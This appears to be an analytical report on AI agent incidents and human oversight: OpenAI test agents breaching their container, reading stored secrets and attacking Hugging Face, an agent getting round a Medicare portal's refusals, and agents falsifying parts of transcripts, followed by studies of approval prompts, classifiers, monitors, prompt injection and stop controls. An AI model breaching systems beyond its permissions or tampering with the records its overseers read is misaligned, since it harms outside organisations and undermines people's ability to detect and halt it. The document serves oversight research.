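The next alert came at 12:03 on 19 July, after agents had spent ten days attacking parts of OpenAI's infrastructure. Responders began stopping the tests five hours and 34 minutes later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and took control of a machine outside their container. At 17:34, three minutes before the stop began, one agent solved its assigned task.

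OpenAI says it stopped the tests shortly after investigating the alert, which suggests that diagnosis took up most of the interval. It does not say when staff linked the alert to ExploitGym or when someone decided to stop the tests, so there is no way to tell how long they waited for permission, if at all.

Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 but did not completely block new ExploitGym runs until 20 July, at least six hours later. In the first hours of that day, they ended six groups of running programs, disabled 311 storage areas and removed 22 administrator accounts, all of which agents had created or used. One person spending ten seconds on each of these 339 items would have needed almost an hour. A script could have done the work much faster, but OpenAI does not say whether its staff used one.

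The model was harder to shut down than the tests. By 23 July, staff had reported that everything running on that family of models was off. Six days later they found another copy in light use. OpenAI also says it stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, but does not explain what was still running by then. A company that keeps many versions of an experimental model can miss one when it tries to turn them off, just as Knight's technician missed one of eight servers when he installed new code.

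An earlier response might have limited the damage to Hugging Face, even if it had been as slow as the one on 19 July. The agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's systems at 16:07 on 11 July. If an alert had reached OpenAI then and the response had taken the same five hours and 34 minutes, staff would have begun stopping the agents at 21:41. By then the agents had stolen several credentials, but they did not get administrator-level access to one of Hugging Face's clusters until around midnight.

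OpenAI's responders did not stop the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and METR could not determine why so many finished at the same time. OpenAI's actions on 19 and 20 July ended the later intrusion into its own systems.

### How Hugging Face responded

Hugging Face had to detect an attack by unknown agents that it could not switch off. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that an AI system that sorts security signals revealed the intrusion. The company wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the attack "earlier this week". The agents obtained the first data on a Saturday, so detection probably took about two days.

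In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of more than 160 an hour. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze the records in hours, which it says would usually take days.

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack commands with commercial AI models, but the models refused because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers. It does not say how long the refusals delayed it. It advises other companies to choose and test such a model before an incident, which would leave one fewer setup step during the emergency.

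OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only to ask as a customer whether its own data was affected. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts how OpenAI discovered its own role in the attack three days later, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that its investigators had found. Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attackers had used them. By then the attack on Hugging Face was over, but if OpenAI had searched its test records on 17 July, it might still have stopped the agents in its own network two days sooner.

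### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website, and nobody noticed until August. The agent was researching public spending on medicines, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. When a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, refused it some information, the agent found a way around the restriction.

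| Date | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | Agent enters the portal without permission | 0 |
| August | OpenAI discovers the access in a wider review | 44 to 74 |
| 10 September | OpenAI notifies Services Australia, which runs the portal | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia informs the national cybersecurity agency | 89 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | 98 |

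Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* reports that the agent read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI found the activity through a review it had started partly because of the Hugging Face attack. Without that attack, OpenAI might have taken even longer to notice.

The portal's operators also missed the breach. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report that the Australian investigation will also examine why government systems failed to detect it. Albanese pointed out that the portal had refused the agent's requests, but a refusal doesn't alert anyone unless the system has been set up to report it. Continued attempts after several refusals would be a fairly obvious thing to report.

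None of these accounts says how or when the agent's run ended. The steps for stopping it could not have mattered much if nobody knew there was anything to stop. The later delays came from decisions about whom to tell. OpenAI took between 10 and 40 days to notify Australia after discovering the access. Kıbrıs Genç TV's *OpenAI Avustralya hükümetinin web sitesini hackledi* reports Albanese's complaint that the company sent its notice to Services Australia's general email address. Services Australia then took five more days to inform the cybersecurity agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and text messages also show delays within the government.

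The harm appears to have been small. The portal held aggregate statistics, and neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Still, late notice gives other intruders more time to use the same weakness. The government has since asked for the data to be moved from the old portal to a better-protected site.

### Where the time went

Jose and Thomas note that Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed that their agents accessed outside systems, but they do not say when those companies detected or stopped the agents.

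OpenAI's incidents lost time at different stages:

| Incident | Before detection | Decision | Steps of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package store, 27 June | 46 days from the first message | Staff advised against stopping | Not taken |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 8 days from the first leak to OpenAI's next alert | Not relevant, because the attack had ended | Not relevant |
| Attack on OpenAI's systems | 10 days | Part of the 5 h 34 min after the alert | At least 6 h to block new tests |
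| Medicare portal | 44 to 74 days | 10 to 40 days to notify Australia | Not reported |

In these incidents, completing the steps faster would have saved hours, while earlier detection or a different decision on 27 June would have saved days or weeks.

### What the companies changed

#### Monitoring

OpenAI's main change is to extend its monitoring of its models' *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a task, for signs of cheating or attempts to get around security. It had concentrated this monitoring on its employees' use of coding agents, and now aims to cover every use in which a model has access to tools, including training and tests. OpenAI claims the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

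That is plausible, because the agents often described openly what they were doing. But OpenAI made this assessment after it knew which behavior to look for, and did not give a false-alarm rate. METR writes that the July tests launched tens of thousands of agents. If the monitor wrongly flagged one in 1,000 agents, 20,000 agents would produce 20 false alarms. After that many, responders might start to dismiss the alarms, as pilots did with early ground-collision warnings.

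The records that a monitor reads also have to be accurate. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so that they appeared to run one command while running another. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records. If not, they are hard to reconcile, and a company that relies on those records to detect misbehavior needs to know whether agents can alter them.

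#### Authority to stop

Under the new rules, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitor finding something worrying, and its most severe alerts page someone at any hour. The people it pages are allowed to end the experiment. If they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The new rule reverses the default of 27 June. The responders that day knew that the activity was real, so the rule would have required them to pause the test if the alert was serious enough to page them. On 19 July, pausing within an hour of the alert would have stopped the agents by 13:03, before they read the 956 secrets at 14:43. These are targets, and OpenAI has given no measured response times.

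The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on weekends. OpenAI does not say whether this slowed its response. Hugging Face has changed its system so that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

#### Shutdown and access

As of August, OpenAI was developing a tool to halt tests across the company by type of test, agent or task. A responder could then stop a whole group of agents without finding each run. OpenAI was also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers a page. Like Auto GCAS on the F-16, this would act when a person has had time to respond and has not. An unnecessary stop would only delay a test, so OpenAI can make the waiting time short.

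Agents that have gained administrator access may be able to interfere with such a control, which Knight's router and a runaway stabilizer could not do. OpenAI acknowledges that models may attack the systems meant to contain them. It has removed the package store from the test environment and now requires high-risk tests to run behind two separate layers of network isolation, with no direct or indirect internet access. These barriers don't depend on anyone noticing a problem, but OpenAI also thought it had closed the way out in early July, so the monitors are still needed in case the agents find another way out.

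OpenAI also found that the longer it let agents work on a task, the more likely they were to join the message board. An automatic limit on that work would have stopped some of them without an alert or a human decision. It would also have made the test less useful, because OpenAI wanted to measure what the models could do with a very high limit.

In a plan published on 26 August, OpenAI promised to clarify who decides whether to pause activity, isolate systems and notify anyone affected. Fifteen days later, it reported the Medicare breach to a general email address.

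## Approval prompts and stop controls for AI agents

OpenAI's staff had to stop agents that were already acting. Many products instead make the agent show its user an *approval prompt*, a request for permission to carry out an action, and wait for the answer. A slow answer delays the agent's work, whereas a delay in stopping a running agent gives it more time to do damage.

Current agents use four arrangements, often in combination:

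| Arrangement | What the person sees | What the person must do | Cost of a slow response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | One command or file change at a time | Allow or refuse each one | Lost work time |
| Approval of a whole plan | A list of intended steps | Edit, accept or reject it | Lost work time at the start |
| Automatic approval within limits | Mostly the exceptions | Set the limits, then answer the exceptions | Lost work time, or damage if the limits miss something |
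| Free action with a stop control | A running record, if they look at it | Notice the problem, decide and stop the agent | Damage |

### From single commands to standing permission

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. By default, it originally asked before running a command or changing a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. People who clicked "approve" often enough stopped paying close attention, a problem known as *approval fatigue*.

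Reading an approval prompt carefully helps only if the prompt shows what the action could do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. The paper examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and inadequate user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt had not told the user enough.

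Many users approve commands in advance. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of active command-line users in June had written a rule that automatically allowed some commands. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python program, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped all permission checks. Unlike an F-4 pilot who armed his missiles early but still decided when to fire, a user with a broad standing rule no longer decides whether each command it covers should run.

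Users' permission choices may not reflect what they want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

### Approving a plan

Magentic-UI (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) is a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, writes code and handles files. The user types a task and receives a plan in plain language, which they can edit directly or change by sending a message. Nothing runs until the user accepts the plan, so they approve its steps as a batch.

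Users can catch a wrong approach by reading an agent's plan before it acts. For example, if someone asks for a laptop charger and the agent plans to search Amazon, a user who knows that only Microsoft's own site sells the official one can correct the plan in seconds. However, the plan cannot show how the agent will handle problems it has not yet encountered.

Magentic-UI asks the user to approve a plan, then asks again before some actions. Its developers label each type of action by whether the user could reverse it. The agent may scroll a page without asking but must ask before uploading a file. Clicking a button may or may not be reversible, so a second AI model judges each case. The user can also pause the agent at any time and take over its browser.

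Twelve people tried the agent for an hour each. They wanted to approve payments, but half thought a prompt before adding something to a shopping cart was unnecessary. Some also found it excessive to have to approve a changed plan after requesting the change themselves.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of its requests to carry out single actions. Anthropic suspects that many people approve single actions by reflex, which is plausible, but plans also give people more to disagree with. A developer may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design, but they wouldn't have that reason to refuse a command that lists files.

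### Letting software answer the prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic made *auto mode* the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. An AI classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. In October, Anthropic announced it would extend the default to most Claude apps.

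As recently as May, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) described screening by risk as the only approach claimed to combine few interruptions with high security, and said no commercial product had adopted it.

Auto mode also makes one kind of mode error easier. It ignores a user's broadest standing rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because those rules would let commands bypass the classifier. The rules apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode, so someone who leaves auto mode to check every command by hand may get no prompt for a Python command because of a rule they wrote months earlier.

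#### How much people catch

Anthropic tested auto mode against 1,053 paid testers, who worked on code in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the test was about.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
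| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. The testers were a poor second check on the classifier because they refused just 5% of the commands it missed. Using both would have caught 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone.

The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more. The share of wrong actions that a confirmation step catches, which is r in the formula for whether the step is worth having, therefore fell by about two-thirds.

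The result favours the product Anthropic was about to make its default. The testers also weren't risking their own projects, and a developer might read a command more carefully if it could delete a year of their work. The comparison also omits how many safe commands the classifier blocked, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

Data from real use show the same pattern, but the evidence is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. An AI model graded the sessions, and users who chose auto mode may have worked on different tasks.

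Willison, a software developer, accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but points out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He worries more about *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. Anthropic commissioned a test in which none of 720 such attacks succeeded against its latest models in auto mode. Even without permission checks, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against those models, which is fewer than one in 720, so the test is better evidence about the models than about auto mode.

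#### What the prompt shows

People do much better when the approval prompt contains the right information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless on their own. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

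Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each person saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, original instructions and full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
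| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The summary may have helped further, but with 20 people per group, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the forbidden actions.

Prompts with summaries worked better but took twice as long as those with short descriptions. At the median times, 100 prompts would take about 55 minutes with summaries and 27 minutes with short descriptions. A developer who faces hundreds of prompts is unlikely to spend that long on them, so summaries suit agents that rarely request approval.

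Even with the short description, the volunteers refused 45% of forbidden actions, compared with the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers caught. The tasks and people differed, and so did the share of dangerous requests. Half of the requests shown to the volunteers were forbidden, whereas the testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones. Everyday use of approval prompts is more like what the testers saw.

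In a survey of 203 developers by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026), 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among those who carefully reviewed the agent's code, 61% said the same, so careful code review did not carry over to the commands an agent runs while it works. Developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than other developers.

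### Supervising an agent's work

A supervisor also has to notice when an agent has finished a task badly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks to do with a coding agent. The agent's code failed the accompanying tests in some tasks, and in others it passed them but contained a hidden defect. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

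Participants easily identified the visible failures but resolved only 28 of 71 hidden defects. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They must have spent some of the extra five minutes on repairs, so the difference overstates how much longer they spent looking for defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

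A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, report similar problems with Magentic-UI. In one study, apparently the same sessions that Mozannar and colleagues describe, 12 people supervised several tasks at once. When they asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, 10 of the 12 attempts produced a wrong answer. In six of those 10, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them found the correct answer.

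The researchers then designed a screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people used both this screen and the old one to judge finished tasks. They were right 77% of the time with the new screen and 73% with the old one, a difference too small to mean much with so few people. When they spotted an error, they took 230 seconds with the new screen and 271 with the old one. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher with the new screen, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The new screen showed a green check mark whenever the agent recorded that it had met a requirement, even if it hadn't.

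#### Steps and time pressure

None of these experiments measured how the number of manual steps affects a person's ability to stop an agent. Hossain and colleagues included tasks of up to 12 steps, but the agent performed them and the person only approved or refused the next one. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) comes closer by comparing confirmations during a task with a single confirmation at the end, using simulated agents that edited images, managed a shopping cart and played a cooking game. However, it tested how to schedule checks to shorten the whole task, not how to halt an agent in an emergency.

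Time pressure has also received little attention. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues set a soft limit of five minutes per task, after which a timer turned red. Participants took under four minutes on average, and the limit was the same for both screens, so the study cannot show how a deadline affects accuracy. In interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, one user of AI tools said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless", but their experiment did not test the effect of rushing.

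*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study to live intervention. Participants watched an agent use websites with deceptive designs, such as pre-ticked boxes for sharing personal data, and could take control at any point. Their supervision helped the agent avoid more of these designs, but they still fell for some of them. Supervising also narrowed their attention and increased their mental effort.

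### An agent that acts every two seconds

Without experimental data, a simple calculation can help show which delays matter. Suppose an agent takes one action every two seconds and begins to do something harmful. Its supervisor needs 30 seconds to notice and 15 seconds to decide. The agent uses six services, such as email, file storage and a payment system, and the supervisor must cut off its access to each one separately, which takes four seconds per service.

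| | Six separate controls | One control |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 30 s | 30 s |
| Decision | 15 s | 15 s |
| Stopping | 24 s | 4 s |
| Total | 69 s | 49 s |
| Actions before the agent stops | About 34 | About 24 |

Using one control instead of six prevents ten actions, but the agent has already taken 22 before the supervisor touches anything. Halving the detection time would prevent seven or eight more. If detection took ten minutes, the agent would take about 319 actions with six controls and 309 with one, so the single control would prevent only 3% of them. In OpenAI's incidents, detection took days, so the share prevented would have been even smaller.

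The order of the steps can matter as much as their number. If only the payment system can do serious harm, a supervisor who cuts it off first ends the danger after 49 seconds, just as a single control would. If the agent spreads its actions evenly over the six services, and each cutoff removes a sixth of them, the agent takes about 29 actions in total instead of 34. There is no such reduction if the agent switches to the services that still work. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents are designed to look for alternative paths when someone denies them permission.

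An automatic limit does not depend on the supervisor noticing anything. An agent that had to pause for approval after every ten actions would stop after 20 seconds. But a harmless ten-minute task of 300 actions would include about 30 pauses. At 16 seconds each, the median for a short prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study, the pauses would add eight minutes, and by the end the supervisor might well be approving by habit. A limit only on risky types of action, such as payments or deletions, would interrupt far less often.

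#### How often users interrupt

In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reports. This share rose to over 40% among users with at least 750 sessions, while the interruption rate rose from 5% to about 9%, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki.

Experienced users thus seem to move from checking actions in advance to stepping in when something looks wrong. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints Anthropic's account, attributes the change to growing trust and to users adjusting a product that required manual approval by default. The data do not show whether people interrupted in time. A high interruption rate could mean that users supervise closely, or that the agent often misunderstands them.

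In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. Their most common reason was that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), and 34% cited a risky or destructive command. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did, so most would struggle to reconstruct the actions they had missed.

The median turn, the stretch of work between one user message and the next, lasted 45 seconds. A turn that short would end before the supervisor in the example had finished deciding. A stop control is therefore of little use in short turns and matters most in long runs, when the user is also least likely to be watching.

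### What a halt leaves behind

Stopping an agent prevents it from choosing new actions but does not necessarily end what it has already started. Whoever stops it may have to deal with running jobs, half-finished changes and credentials that still work.

A job that an agent starts on another computer can keep running after the agent is stopped. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent tried to shut down programs across about 2,000 groups on a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. If it had let them through, halting the agent a few seconds later would probably not have cancelled the queued deletions. A stop control for such an agent therefore also has to cancel its queued and running jobs.

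Stopping an agent is most awkward when it is halfway through a change. Suppose an agent is moving 1,000 customer records to a new database by copying each one and later deleting the original. Someone stops it after it has copied 600 records and deleted 500 of the originals. The old database now lacks 500 records and the new one lacks 400, so neither is safe to use on its own. If the agent had copied and checked all the records before deleting any, stopping it during the copying would have left the old database complete. Designers can make many changes safe to interrupt in this way, but nobody can recall an email or a payment that has already gone out.

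A password or access token that the agent used may also still work after its program ends, and the agent may have created new accounts, as OpenAI's agents did. Disabling all of these at once is the safest way to keep the agent out. But it can lock out the people who have to finish or reverse a change, so they need separate credentials that the agent has never held.

A safe halt therefore requires blocking new actions, canceling pending jobs, disabling the agent's access, and recording what was complete. In the example, the single four-second control would be much less useful if it only blocked new actions. If one control runs all the steps, someone must test the whole sequence before an emergency, because a forgotten service or account would keep working unnoticed.

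Pausing an agent is less disruptive than stopping it. Magentic-UI saves the session's state so that the user can correct something and let the agent continue. Some participants also wanted to restart from an earlier step. Doing so can restore the agent's plan, but not a file that the agent has since deleted. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user could recover from an action. This information would also help a supervisor decide how urgently to stop the agent.

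### Article 14 and the limits of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. An agent that screens job applicants would usually be high-risk, but a coding agent is not high-risk merely because it can act on its own.

Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

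- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it;
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse it;
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and the later one to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

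Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a stop button or "similar procedure" that halts the system in a "safe state". A button that left customer records split between two databases would arguably not meet this requirement. But Article 14 doesn't limit how many steps a stop may involve or how long it may take, so a procedure using six separate controls might qualify. The American nuclear standard, by contrast, required designers to allow a minute for each manipulation. A technical standard for AI could similarly require providers to measure how long a typical supervisor takes to detect a fault and halt the system.

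The best argument for human oversight is that users know things about what they want that the system does not. Participants in the aquarium task disagreed about whether to use average, maximum or weekend prices, and no classifier could have settled that for them. Mozannar and colleagues also tested how much outside knowledge could help by having a second AI model play a user with extra information about each task. Magentic-UI's success rate rose from 30% to 52%, although it asked this simulated user for help in only 10% of tasks. A real user would be slower and less consistent, but the result suggests that a few well-chosen questions can help a great deal.

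The argument against relying on human oversight is that the person overseeing an agent may provide little protection. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands, and Dissanayake and colleagues' participants were confident about most of the defects they missed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn that long records of an agent's actions create "an illusion of accountability". Article 14 requires providers to make people aware of automation bias, but awareness may not be enough, since the developers who knew about security incidents did not approve actions more carefully.

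Automatic checks can take over much of the routine work. Hossain and colleagues found that they can also stop actions that look harmless individually. Their monitor tracked where each file's contents came from. For one agent, letting the monitor block actions itself reduced the share of attacks that caused a forbidden effect from 43% to 5%. Such a monitor can enforce only stated restrictions, so a person still has to set them.

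Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice depends on users being much more careful than the testers in its experiment, who caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Someone who knows the system, sees one such request a week and would have to repair the damage may well do better, but the experiment did not test such reviewers.
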